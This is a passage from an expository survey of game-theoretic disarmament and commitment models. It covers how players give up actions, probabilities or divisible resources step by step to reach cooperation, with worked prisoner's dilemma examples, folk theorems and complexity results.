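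Cooperation in the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma requires both players to restrict their actions, but they don't have to take turns. Suppose both players are to delete Defect at the same moment. If Column secretly planned to keep Defect, Row would see this before the final game and respond with Painful, leaving Column with 0.5 instead of 3. The possibility of retaliation therefore makes both players willing to delete Defect.

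Players who give up actions over several rounds can reach outcomes that they could not reach in a single round. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) gives a game with five actions per player in which each deletion of an action leads to a better equilibrium.

| Row still has | Column still has | An equilibrium of what remains | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | both play e | 1, 1 |
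| a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d, e | both play d | 2, 2 |
| a, b, c, d | a, b, c | both play c | 3, 4 |
| a, b | a, b, c | both play b | 6, 5 |
| a, b | a | both play a | 9, 10 |

In a single round, the players can get at most 2 each unless they randomize over what to give up. If Column committed to a immediately, Row would do better to keep e, which gives Row 10 against a, while a gives 9. With several rounds, Row gives up d and e before Column commits to a. Randomizing in a single round allows an equilibrium in which Row averages 5 and Column 3, still well below 9 and 10.

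Ishii presents this game as an exception to Bade and colleagues' claim that the number of rounds makes no difference, but the two results concern different kinds of game. In Bade and colleagues' model, an action is a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, and players can only restrict themselves to an unbroken range of that scale. Each player's payoff has a single peak as that player's own action varies. The 2006 version of their paper says that the theory does not extend to finite games with mixed strategies, so it does not apply to most games with a short list of separate actions.

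Bade and colleagues found that, in their class of games, commitments rarely lead all the way to an efficient outcome, one that allows no further Pareto improvement. They apply the model to countries that undercut each other's taxes to attract business. Two countries can moderate this race to the bottom by restricting the tax rates they may set, even without an international authority to punish violations.

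Repeating a game also lets players keep a threat in reserve. *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (1998) adds a single round of commitment before a fixed number of repetitions of the dilemma. With enough repetitions, both players cooperate every time in one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without the commitment round, they would defect throughout, because a promise to cooperate in the last repetition is not credible. An action in a repeated game is a complete plan for all the repetitions, so a player can give up plans that betray a cooperator and keep plans that retaliate. This gives the ordinary dilemma something like Painful.

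### The equilibrium in which nobody disarms

Players who can disarm will not necessarily do so. In every disarmament game there is a Nash equilibrium in which Row immediately chooses Play and both players behave as they would have without the deletion stage. Column plans to choose Play and use its original strategy whatever Row gives up, so Row gains nothing by giving up actions.

In the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's plan is an empty threat. If Row deleted Defect, Column would get 3 by following and only 0.5 by choosing Play. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the bad equilibrium, and Row can confidently delete Defect first. Taking turns matters here because in a single simultaneous round, each player can give up everything except Defect, and neither can do better by changing that choice alone. Mutual defection then survives even though every later response is credible. More generally,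 Ishii notes that any pure equilibrium of the original game can survive in Renou's model in this way.

Requiring credibility does not remove the bad outcome from every disarmament game. For games in which players give up resources with separate effects, Deng and Conitzer prove that any equilibrium payoffs of the original game are still possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the disarmament game. They think it reasonable to expect players to choose a better equilibrium if they can find one, but this is a judgement about behaviour that does not follow from their theorems.

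In some games, a small change to the rules can remove the bad equilibrium. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) studies games in which players can restrict their own actions over as many rounds as they like, though each restriction slightly lowers that player's payoff. A player can also announce that they will make no further commitments. In the stag hunt, every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players don't randomize over commitments leads to the good outcome, and the players can reach it without giving up any actions.

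The stag hunt payoffs used earlier show why. If Row expected both players to be aggressive and get 2, Row could give up aggression at a small cost. Column would then be friendly, and Row would get nearly 5. The players also would not both bind themselves to aggression, because once Column has done so, Row will be aggressive anyway and can avoid the cost of committing. A player who feared the bad outcome could have prevented it by committing, so not committing is a sign that the player expects the good outcome.

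This argument works only if one player can bring about the good outcome alone, which is possible in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Dutta and Ishii also point out that the power to commit does not always lead to more efficient outcomes in other games.

### When an outsider removes the action

A government or other authority might take the harmful action away. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) considers an institutional designer who deletes Defect for both players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Deng and Conitzer use. Both players can then only cooperate, and each gets 3. No action like Painful is necessary, because neither player has to give up Defect while the other can still use it. Deleting Defect for Row alone would not help, so the method requires an authority with power over both players, and there may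 be no such authority over two rival countries.

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues prefer deletion to milder reforms because they assume that people stay in an existing equilibrium for as long as it remains one, so adding a better option is not enough if the old behaviour is still a best response to itself. A voluntary disarmament stage adds options, but refusing to disarm always remains a Nash equilibrium. Their assumption therefore implies that the players would stay in the old equilibrium, even in the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas Deng and Conitzer expect the players to disarm. Neither view rests on observations of people who had the chance to disarm, and Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues describe their own examples, which range from climate policy to financial reform, as illustrations of the theory rather than tests of it.

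## Giving up actions gradually

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, whoever deletes Defect first has nothing more to give up in exchange, so the other player keeps Defect and plays it. Deng and Conitzer avoid this by letting players give up an action gradually. In mixed disarmament, each player has a limit, initially 1, on the probability of playing each action. On each turn, a player either chooses Play or permanently lowers one or more of their own limits. The other rules are the same as for deletions.

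In the prisoner's dilemma, the players need to limit only how often they defect. If Row defects with probability p and Column with probability q, Row expects pq + 4p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 3 + p − 3q. Column expects 3 + q − 3p. Each player therefore defects as often as their limit allows. A player who lowers their own limit by 0.1 loses 0.1 and gives the other player 0.3, so if both players do this, each gains 0.2.

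### The trouble with a last step

Suppose the players plan ten steps, taking turns to lower their limits by 0.2 until both reach 0. Column takes the last step, which lowers Column's payoff by 0.2. Row has nothing left to give up in return, so Column does better by choosing Play. Row can foresee this and has no reason to take the ninth step, so Column has no reason to take the eighth, and so on back to the first. Any plan with a known last step fails for the same reason, however small the steps. This reasoning also rules out cooperation when self-interested players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times.

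A player can keep lowering a limit forever by repeatedly halving it. A plan with no end would avoid the problem, but the players would never get to play the game.

### Stopping at random

Deng and Conitzer's solution is to toss a coin after every step. With probability δ it comes up heads, and the players stop disarming and play within the limits they have reached. Otherwise the next player takes a step. The process is certain to end, but no player knows when they are taking the last step.

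On each turn, a player multiplies their limit on Defect by a factor k between 0 and 1. To see which values of δ and k work, we can compare the cost of each step with the benefit of the other player's next step:

- When Row moves, both limits equal some number x. Lowering its own limit to kx costs Row (1 − k)x. If the coin allows another step, Column makes an equal cut, which is worth three times as much to Row. Row's step pays for itself on average if 3(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ can be at most 2/3.
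- When Column moves, Row's limit is already down to kx. Column's cut also costs (1 − k)x, but Row's next cut is smaller, from kx to k²x. Column's step pays for itself on average if 3(1 − δ)k ≥ 1, so k must be at least 1/(3(1 − δ)).

Deng and Conitzer reach the same conditions by adding up the payoffs from every possible stopping point. When δ = 2/3, the smallest permitted k is 1, which means no reduction, so δ must be strictly below 2/3. The condition on k prevents each cut from being too deep, because the next cut would then be too small to repay the player who has to move now.

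The table shows what each player expects at the start when k takes its smallest permitted value.

| Chance of stopping after each step | Average number of steps | Smallest k | Row expects | Column expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 2.53 | 2.89 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.34 | 2.95 | 2.99 |

Row does worse because it moves first, and the coin may end the process before Column responds. Both players still expect more than the 1 they would get without disarming.

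When heads comes up, both players would do better by agreeing to carry on, so it helps if they can't control the stopping rule. An outside event could replace the coin. For example, two countries might disarm in stages, knowing that a crisis could break out at any time and force them to rely on their remaining weapons. The calculation holds only if the chance of a crisis is low enough at every stage.

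As δ approaches 0, both expected payoffs approach 3. Deng and Conitzer therefore simplify their analysis by treating the process as if it went on forever and the players then received the payoffs their limits were approaching. In this infinite-length model, a player keeps to the plan as long as choosing Play never gives more than the plan's final payoff. The simplification is harmless when δ is small, because a low enough δ keeps any player's gain from abandoning the same plan in the coin-toss version below any positive amount we choose.

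### A larger temptation

Deng and Conitzer's next example raises the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 12. Row's expected payoff becomes 3 + 9p − 3q − 8pq, and both players still want to defect as often as possible.

In this game the players cannot lower their limits all the way to 0. If both limits were 1/2, each player would expect 4 by choosing Play, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. They also cannot skip the limits at which stopping is attractive. For example, if Row cut its limit from 3/4 to 0 while Column's was still 3/4, Column could choose Play and expect 9.75.

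The players have no reason to regret this, because they both prefer 4 to 3. They can aim for (4, 4) by lowering their limits towards 1/2. On each turn, Row lowers its limit until Column would get exactly 4 by choosing Play, and Column then lowers its own limit to match. If both limits are now p(t), Row's next limit p(t+1) has to satisfy

3 + 9p(t) − 3p(t+1) − 8p(t)p(t+1) = 4,

which gives

p(t+1) = (9p(t) − 1) / (8p(t) + 3).

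Starting from 1, the limits are 0.727, 0.629, 0.580, 0.552 and so on, approaching 0.5.

| Player to move | Row's limit | Column's limit | Mover's payoff from choosing Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Column | 0.727 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Row | 0.727 | 0.727 | 3.13 |
| Column | 0.629 | 0.727 | 4.00 |
| Row | 0.629 | 0.629 | 3.61 |
| Column | 0.580 | 0.629 | 4.00 |

Row always prefers to continue, while Column is indifferent between continuing and stopping. If Row lowered its limits slightly more slowly, Column would also strictly prefer to continue.

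### The folk theorem

These examples illustrate a theorem by Deng and Conitzer. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of mixed strategies produces it. If a feasible pair gives each player more than their security level in the original game, then the infinite-length version of mixed disarmament has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets at least their payoff from that pair. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma both security levels are 1, so the players can reach 3 each without an action like Painful.

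They call this a folk theorem after a famous result about repeated games, which was widely known among game theorists before anyone published it. If two players repeat a game forever and care enough about the future, they can sustain any payoffs above their security levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both can cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who defects gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If each round has the same chance of being followed by another, this deters defection when that chance is at least 1/3. The coin-toss protocol has almost the same requirement, that the chance of another step be above 1/3.

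Playing only once also limits what the players in a disarmament game can achieve. In the game with the temptation of 12, repeated play would let them take turns exploiting each other, so each would get 12 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 6. Mixed disarmament cannot coordinate their actions like this. If the players choose independently and get equal payoffs, neither can expect more than 4.125, which they reach when each defects with probability 3/8.

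Disarmament makes it easier to get players to randomize. In a repeated game, a player will usually mix two actions only if they are indifferent between them, and that indifference can depend on exactly how much they value the future. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Hörner, Solan and Takahashi, 2025) studies equilibria that must hold for every sufficiently high degree of patience. If players see only imperfect public signals and have no public randomizing device, such equilibria almost always consist of pure actions or of equilibria of the game played once. In mixed disarmament, a player can randomize without being indifferent. For example, a player who can defect with probability at most 1/2 would prefer to defect all the time, but the limit makes them cooperate at least half the time.

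Deng and Conitzer's theorem covers payoffs only slightly above the security levels as well as much better ones, so it doesn't predict which payoffs players will reach. As with deletions, refusing to disarm is still an equilibrium, and the punishments in the proof may be empty threats. The punishments are credible in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player punishes by choosing Play and defecting as much as the limit allows. A player who expects no further cuts from the other side wants to do this anyway.

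By contrast, the folk theorem for repeated games has versions in which the punishments are credible. Hörner and colleagues show that such a version holds even under their stricter requirement, provided the security level is suitably adjusted and players can see each other's actions.

### Finding the steps

Deng and Conitzer prove the theorem by giving an algorithm that produces the sequence of limits:

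1. Choose a target pair of payoffs and mixed strategies that produce it.
2. Give each player a number θ that starts at 1. The player's limit on an action is the action's probability in the target strategy plus θ times the remaining distance to 1. All the limits are therefore 1 at the start, and they would equal the target probabilities if θ reached 0.
3. Let the player whose turn it is lower their θ as far as possible without raising the other player's security level above the other player's target payoff.
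4. Let the other player do the same, and keep alternating. Stop if the player to move cannot lower their θ any further.

A player's cuts weaken their ability to punish, which may raise what the other player can guarantee. Step 3 keeps that guarantee from exceeding the target, so the other player has no reason to choose Play. The process reaches or converges to limits at which each player's security level equals their target. Any equilibrium within those limits gives each player at least their target, because a player who expected less could switch to the strategy that guarantees it.

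In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a target of (3, 3), θ is the limit on Defect. Row first cuts its limit to 1/3, since Column can then get 3 + 1 − 3(1/3) = 3 by choosing Play. Column then cuts its limit to 1/9, Row cuts its limit again to 1/27, and each further limit is a third of the one before.

In the game with a temptation of 12, the same target produces limits that approach 3/4 and never go below it. Both players then get 3 without reaching full cooperation. They do better if they aim for (4, 4) instead.

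The mixed version avoids the hardest part of planning deletions, choosing which actions to keep, because the target strategy determines how the limits fall relative to one another. Each turn requires only one new number.

To find that number, a linear program has to check the other player's payoff against infinitely many mixed strategies. Deng and Conitzer avoid this by calculating the other player's best reply directly. This reply puts as much probability as the limits allow on the action with the highest payoff, then on the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. The program then only has to consider replies built this way.

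### How many rounds it takes

The exact plan can be infinitely long, but a short one can approximate it. Let each player have n actions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Deng and Conitzer prove that for any small number ε, a plan with a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε brings both security levels within nε of their targets. The result is an nε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than nε by deviating. For a fixed n, halving this limit on the gain doubles the bound on the number of rounds.

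Some games need far fewer steps. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with the original payoffs, six steps reduce Row's limit to 1/243 and Column's to 1/729. If the players stop there, Row gets 3 and Column gets about 2.989. Neither player could have gained more than about 0.011 by leaving the plan at any point.

The argument about the last step still holds despite this bound. Column would still gain 0.011 by skipping the sixth step, so perfectly self-interested players who knew that the process would end there would refuse to begin. The approximate result assumes that players ignore such small gains. If they don't, they need an uncertain ending, such as the coin toss.

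### Enforcing a limit on a probability

An inspector can check that a country has destroyed a missile, but nobody can directly see the probability that it would use one. Deng and Conitzer suggest three ways to address this, each of which requires a further assumption.

One option is to rely on reputation, as in security patrols, by letting the other player compare the limit with the frequencies of many earlier actions. This is difficult if the limit keeps changing. For example, to tell a limit of 0.629 from one of 0.580, the other player would need to see about 400 actions before the difference reached two standard errors. If these were all actions towards the same opponent, the two players would also be playing a repeated game, which can support cooperation without any disarmament.

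Players could instead tie their options to an outside random event, such as the weather in Deng and Conitzer's example. If it is cloudy 30 percent of the time and a player cannot use an action on cloudy days, the player can use that action with at most 70 percent probability. The players would have to choose Play before knowing the weather, since otherwise each could look for a day when only the other was restricted.

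It also matters whether the players' restrictions are independent. Take the game with the temptation of 12, and suppose that each player can defect on half of all days. If both can defect on the same days, they both defect on those days and both cooperate on the rest, for an average payoff of 2. If the restrictions are independent, they average 4. If each can defect only on days when the other cannot, they average 6. Tying the restrictions to a well-chosen outside event can therefore give the players a higher average payoff than the independent limits in the theorem. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference whether the restrictions are independent, because each player's gain from defecting is the same whatever the other does.

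The remaining suggestion is to read the probabilities as shares of something divisible. A limit of one half could mean that a country may devote at most half its forces to attack. This is easier to inspect and involves no chance. Deng and Conitzer prove a similar theorem in *Disarmament Games with Resources* for resources that players give up in fractions. But a share doesn't necessarily affect payoffs as a probability would. If a player attacks with probability one half, their expected payoff is halfway between the payoffs from attacking and not attacking, while half an army may be nearly as dangerous as a whole one, or almost useless.

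### Cooperation that cannot be undone

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study how the shape of the payoffs affects gradual cooperation. In each period, two players each choose a level of cooperation, which they can raise later but never lower. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's. The players receive a payoff every period, and a discount factor d between 0 and 1 determines how much the next period counts compared with the present one.

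Irreversibility in this model prevents players from withdrawing cooperation they have already given, but it also prevents them from punishing a cheat by returning to the original level of defection. The only credible punishment is to withhold further increases in cooperation. The players must therefore always have something left to offer, so they cannot move to full cooperation at once. Schelling's advice to split a large exchange into instalments rests on the same idea.

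When costs and benefits are proportional to the level of cooperation, players can come as close as they like to full cooperation if d is above a critical value, but never cooperate at all if it is below. With the payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the critical value is 1/3, and on the best path the part of Defect that each player has yet to give up is multiplied by 1/(3d) every period. If d is the probability that the process continues, this factor equals the smallest k in Deng and Conitzer's protocol. The two models agree because a single payoff received when the process ends at random has the same expected value as a stream of suitably discounted payoffs.

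The same formula applies to people contributing to a shared project. Suppose each of two contributors gets 75 cents of benefit for every dollar either of them gives. Neither would give anything alone, though each dollar gives them $1.50 of benefit in total. If d is 0.9, each can contribute about 63 percent of their share of the total cost at first, then 23 percent, then 9 percent, and progressively less after that.

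Results are less favourable when payoffs curve smoothly. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player receives the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of their own. Both would do best at a level of 1, but with d at 0.8, the best path starts at 0.4 and never rises above 0.8. At level c, a small increase lowers the player's own payoff by c times its size, while an equal increase by the other player next period is worth only 0.8 times its size, so the loss exceeds the gain once c passes 0.8. Each player's payoff approaches 0.48 per period instead of 0.5, a modest shortfall here that disappears as the players become more patient.

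Patience doesn't help if most of the benefit arrives only at the very end. Lockwood and Thomas consider players who lose half a point per unit of their own cooperation and gain one point per unit of the other's. When the other's cooperation reaches its maximum of 1, the gain jumps to 2, so full cooperation would give each player 1.5. But neither will take the final step, because the other would have nothing further to offer in return. Even extremely patient players average only about 0.5. Disarmament could face the same obstacle if a country felt safe only after its rival had destroyed its last missile.

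Deng and Conitzer's players take turns, while Lockwood and Thomas's move at the same time. Taking turns cannot create better equilibria in Lockwood and Thomas's model, but players who value the future almost as much as the present can come arbitrarily close to the best symmetric payoff whether or not they take turns. *Monotone games with positive spillovers* (Gale, 2001) studies a broader class of games in which players can never lower their actions, a restriction Gale interprets as a form of partial commitment. Lockwood and Thomas note that his results imply that players can eventually reach full cooperation in the turn-taking version of their model if they don't discount the future at all.

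Lockwood and Thomas suggest applications to reducing arms, scrapping fishing boats, investing in cleaner technology and closing surplus factories, where each step would be impossible or expensive to reverse. But gradual progress alone is not evidence of irreversibility. Countries have also cut tariffs in stages, even though governments can easily raise them again. A common explanation is that early cuts change the economy in ways that make later cheating less attractive.

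### Steps that the other player cannot see exactly

All these plans assume that players see each step precisely. In Guéron (2015), *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, two players can make irreversible contributions to a public project, but they observe each other's contributions with a small error. When the error varies smoothly, neither player ever contributes anything, however small the error is.

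The gradual plans are fragile partly because of their structure. Near the end, only small increases remain, so a player has little left to lose from punishment. A slight shortfall is also hard to distinguish from an error. If players stop taking the late steps, the earlier steps lose the reward that made them worthwhile.

Repeated games are more robust, since players can punish by withdrawing cooperation they already give. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) proves a folk theorem for players who see only noisy public signals, in which even very poor monitoring can support cooperation if the players are patient enough. *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which imperfect monitoring persistently reduced people's contributions.

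The method of verification matters for gradual disarmament because Guéron's result applies when errors are spread smoothly around the true level, as in an estimate of the share of a country's budget spent on weapons, but not when an inspection establishes exactly how many missiles remain. Even with exact inspections, however, the steps cannot become arbitrarily small, because missiles come in whole numbers.

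## Giving up resources instead of actions

A country that scraps its missiles gives up every plan that uses them, including launching them alone or to support an invasion. In their 2018 paper, Deng and Conitzer study players who give up resources, such as weapons, instead of individual actions. Each set of resources a player could use is a separate action, so a player with 20 resources has over a million actions. Giving up one resource removes half of those actions. But no player can give up the action of using nothing, because it requires no resources.

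### Adding up the effects

In a multi-resource game, each player chooses which of their resources to use. Each resource has fixed values to its owner and to the other player, and either value can be negative. A player's payoff is the total value to them of all the resources that either player uses. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has this form if each player starts with 3 points and has one resource worth 1 to its owner and −3 to the other player. Using the resource is then the same as defecting.

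Because the values add up, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player uses every resource that benefits them and none that harms them. They may or may not use resources whose value to them is zero. A player's security level, the payoff they can guarantee, is the total value of their own beneficial resources minus the harm from every resource the other player could use against them.

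The disarmament stage works as before, except that players take turns permanently giving up resources.

### An example with two resources

In Deng and Conitzer's first example, each player has two resources, x and y.

| | Value to its owner | Value to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −2 |
| y | 0 | −2 |

Both players use x, because it benefits them. In the best equilibrium neither uses y, and each gets 1 − 2 = −1. Both would get 0 if nobody used anything. They can reach this outcome in three steps:

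1. Row gives up x.
2. Column gives up x and y.
3. Row gives up y.

This plan gives each player 0, so it passes the earlier test if the player about to move can never guarantee more than 0.

| Row still has | Column still has | Player to move | That player's security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | Row | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 |
| y | x, y | Column | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| y | nothing | Row | 0 |

Row must keep y until the end. If Row gave up both resources at once, Column could keep x and get 1, while Row would get −2 or less. As long as Row has y, Column can expect only −1 from keeping x. Row loses nothing by giving up y in the last step, since Row gains nothing by using it, and Column then doesn't need to rely on Row's goodwill.

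### Threats that cost nothing to carry out

In Deng and Conitzer's earlier model, a plan could depend on punishments that nobody would want to carry out. In multi-resource games, they can exclude such plans by requiring subgame perfection, which is practical because it is easy to find the equilibria of the game that remains after any series of steps.

This requirement rules out two kinds of punishment. A player will not use a resource that harms them, so they cannot credibly threaten to use it. They also cannot credibly threaten to withhold a resource that benefits both sides, such as a profitable trade route, because they would rather use it. Deng and Conitzer define the security level against a self-preserving player as the most a player can guarantee when the other never acts against their own interest in these ways. This level is at least as high as the ordinary security level, because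 the opponent has fewer ways to punish. A plan can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it passes the earlier test with this new level in place of the old one.

The two-resource plan passes because using y doesn't reduce its owner's payoff. If using y reduced that payoff by 0.1, Column's ordinary security level after Row's first step would still be −1, but against a self-preserving Row, Column could guarantee 1 by keeping x, since Row would no longer retaliate. Column would therefore refuse to give up x, so Row would not take the first step.

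The plan also fails if y is slightly profitable. If y gave its owner 0.1, Row would use it against Column, so the threat would be credible. But Row would also keep y and use it after Column had disarmed, leaving Column with −2, so Column would do better to keep both resources and get −0.9.

The same difficulty arises whenever players want to reach a state in which nobody uses any resources. When the last player with a profitable resource is about to give it up, the other player has no profitable resources left. The other player's only credible threat is then to use a resource from which they neither gain nor lose anything. This condition is hard to meet in practice, because using a weapon nearly always benefits or harms its owner to some degree.

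Even when y is worth exactly zero, subgame perfection does not guarantee disarmament. Row is indifferent about using y, so leaving it unused is just as credible as using it. If Column expects Row to leave it unused, Column will keep x, and Row will do better to keep x too. In the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, Row strictly prefers to retaliate, so subgame perfection rules out the bad equilibrium.

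### Choosing what to give up first

As with actions, finding a plan with at most two rounds is easy. With three rounds, the first player must decide what to keep as a threat. Deng and Conitzer prove that this problem is weakly NP-complete, which means it is hard in general but manageable when the values are not too large.

Their proof uses the problem of choosing some numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Leaving out some tiny adjustments, we can illustrate it with a Row who has four weapons worth 3, 5, 6 and 8 to Row. Each harms Column by the same amount. The remaining resources are as follows:

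- Row has a threat worth 0 to Row and −11 to Column.
- Column has a weapon worth 22 to Column and −22 to Row.
- Column also has a threat worth 0 to Column and −11 to Row.

The aim is for neither player to use anything. Suppose Row first gives up weapons worth r in total. Column could then keep everything and guarantee 22 − (22 − r) − 11 = r − 11, so r can be at most 11. If Column gives up its weapon but keeps its threat, Row can guarantee (22 − r) − 11 = 11 − r, so r must be at least 11. Row must therefore give up weapons worth exactly 11, either those worth 3 and 8 or those worth 5 and 6.

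With 50 weapons, Row would have over a quadrillion combinations to consider. A computer can avoid checking them all by going through the weapons one at a time and recording which totals are possible so far. If the values are whole numbers that add up to 1,000, it has at most 1,001 totals to record. Deng and Conitzer use this approach, called dynamic programming, for any fixed number of rounds. The work grows with the size of the numbers, so it becomes impractical when the values have many digits.

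Without a limit on the number of rounds, the problem is strongly NP-complete, meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers are small. The proof uses a game in which Row must give up weapons worth exactly the same total in each round, and Column answers each time by giving up one large weapon. Suppose Row's weapons are worth 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and each round requires a total of 20. Row must give up 6, 6 and 8 in one round and 6, 7 and 7 in the other. With a longer list, Row can choose a group with the right total and then find that the remaining weapons can't be divided into groups with that total.

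Two countries looking for a short plan could make the search easier by valuing their weapons in round numbers, if they were willing to accept the small errors this introduces. Rounding might not help them find a long plan. Both results still hold if the punishments must be credible, or if the players are looking for the outcome with the highest total payoff.

### Giving up a share at a time

Now suppose each player has only x, worth 1 to its owner and −2 to the other player. If x is indivisible, neither player will give it up first, because the other would keep x and get 1. Deng and Conitzer show that players can overcome this problem if they can give up fractions of a resource. In their example, each player halves their remaining share of x on every turn.

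| Row's share | Column's share | Player to move | Row's payoff if they stop | Column's payoff if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Row | −1 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | Column | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Row | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | Column | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | Row | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both payoffs approach 0 as the process continues, but Column can get exactly 0 by choosing Play on its first turn. Column is therefore willing to continue only if the process is sure to go on forever. If the process might end after any step, Column does better to stop at once.

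Smaller cuts avoid this problem. Suppose the players toss a coin after every step, as in mixed disarmament, and stop with probability 0.1. By the same calculation as before, each cut leaves the player who makes it no worse off if players keep at least 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 56 percent, of their current share. Deng and Conitzer's general algorithm uses even smaller cuts. In this game, each player gives up a quarter of what they have left on every turn. After Row's first cut, Column would get 1 − 2(0.75) = −0.5 by stopping, so it has a clear reason to continue.

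### More than two players

Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for resources that players can give up in fractions. For any payoffs that meet two conditions, some Nash equilibrium of the disarmament game leads to them. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by each using some share of their resources, without anyone using a resource that harms its owner, and each player's payoff must exceed their security level at the start. The restriction on harmful resources is necessary because players can always choose not to use a resource, so nobody can commit to using one that harms them.

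The earlier folk theorem for mixed disarmament covered only two players, and its punishments could be empty threats. The theorem for giving up resources covers any number of players, and it also holds for subgame-perfect equilibria if the payoffs exceed the security levels against self-preserving players. It doesn't require a costless threat, because players who give up fractions of their resources always have some profitable ones left to use against a cheat.

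Suppose three countries each have a resource worth 1 to its owner and −0.6 to each of the others. If they all use it, each gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If only two disarm, those two get −0.6 each and the third gets 1, so all three must disarm for everyone to benefit. Any one country could safely cut its resource to 2/3, because another country that then stopped the disarmament would get 1 − 0.6(2/3 + 1) = 0, the same as if all three disarmed. But if two countries made this cut in turn, the third could get 1 − 0.6(4/3) = 0.2 by stopping.

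The algorithm avoids this by calculating how far one player could go alone and having each of the n players take 1/n of that step. Here each country cuts its share to 8/9. Once two of them have done so, the third would get about −0.07 by stopping, so it joins them. The rules also let players pass, because two players sometimes need to alternate while a third waits. If all players pass in succession, the disarmament stage ends.

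To get within a small distance of the target payoffs, the players need a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to n² log(1/ε), where n is the number of players and the distance is less than ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the resources. Doubling the number of players multiplies this bound by four, while reducing ε from 1 percent to 0.01 percent doubles it. The same reduction in ε would multiply the bound for mixed disarmament by 100, because that bound is proportional to 1/ε. In the two-player game with only x, the algorithm brings each share below 1 percent after 17 cuts by each player, and below 0.01 percent after 33.

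These plans are not necessarily the shortest. For two players, Deng and Conitzer give a simple rule that minimizes the number of rounds:

- Players give up resources that harm neither side on their first turn, because these are useless for punishment.
- They keep resources that don't benefit their owner until their last turn, because these are useful only for punishment.
- They give up the remaining resources in order, starting with those that benefit their owner most for each unit of harm to the other player. On each turn, they stop when the other player could guarantee exactly their target payoff.

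Under this rule, when each player has only x, Row cuts its share to 1/2, Column cuts its own to 1/4, Row cuts again to 1/8, and so on. This is faster than the halving schedule, but each cut leaves the other player indifferent between continuing and stopping, so a small change could upset the shortest plan.

With many players, deciding whether a plan with a given number of rounds exists is strongly NP-complete, even if each player has only one resource. The algorithm can still find a workable plan quickly, but the players may not be able to tell whether a much shorter one exists.

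### Resources that affect each other

Deng and Conitzer suggest that future models could add resources that interact, imperfect observation of what others have given up, and the possibility of re-arming. Later research addresses parts of these problems, mostly in other kinds of games.

Interaction can make retaliation attractive. In the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma, playing Painful is better than playing Cooperate against a defector, but worse against a cooperator. No additive game can include such an action, because each resource has the same value to its owner whatever the other player does. Nor can an additive game represent an air defence system that is worth switching on only during an attack. The additive model therefore leaves out the weapons that seem best suited to credible punishment. Deng and Conitzer say that their positive results for fractions would hold under a much weaker assumption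 than additivity, but they don't develop this.

There is already a large literature on one kind of interaction, found in Colonel Blotto games. Two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, so the value of a unit depends on where the opponent's units are. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys these games. In the classic version, however, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so no outcome is better for both. Each player's equilibrium payoff is also their security level, and a player can't raise that level by discarding forces. A useful model of disarmament would need interacting resources and something for both sides to gain.

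### Seeing what the other side has given up

Deng and Conitzer's players always know exactly what the others have left. Guéron's result on gradual contributions suggests that this assumption matters for fractions, since even small errors in observing irreversible steps can prevent cooperation. Commitments to mixed strategies have a similar weakness. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives one example in which a leader's advantage disappears when the follower has seen only a limited number of the leader's past actions, and another in which the same uncertainty helps the leader.

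Players might instead check compliance afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, treat disarmament as a promise not to use a weapon, which others can verify by watching the game. This removes the need to inspect stockpiles, but a court or a concern for reputation must then deter violations. A penalty after the game does little to help a country that the first violation would destroy.

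Better inspection can also put the inspected state at risk. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to be sure that a state is complying may also learn things that make it easier to attack. In a disarmament game, observing the other player's remaining resources takes no effort and reveals nothing that would help in a fight.

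### Re-arming

If players can re-arm, they can cheat after an agreement, but the others can also restore their ability to punish. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) shows both effects in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. Each year, players earn one point for each supply centre they control, minus one for each military unit they have. They can disband units to earn more points and rebuild them later.

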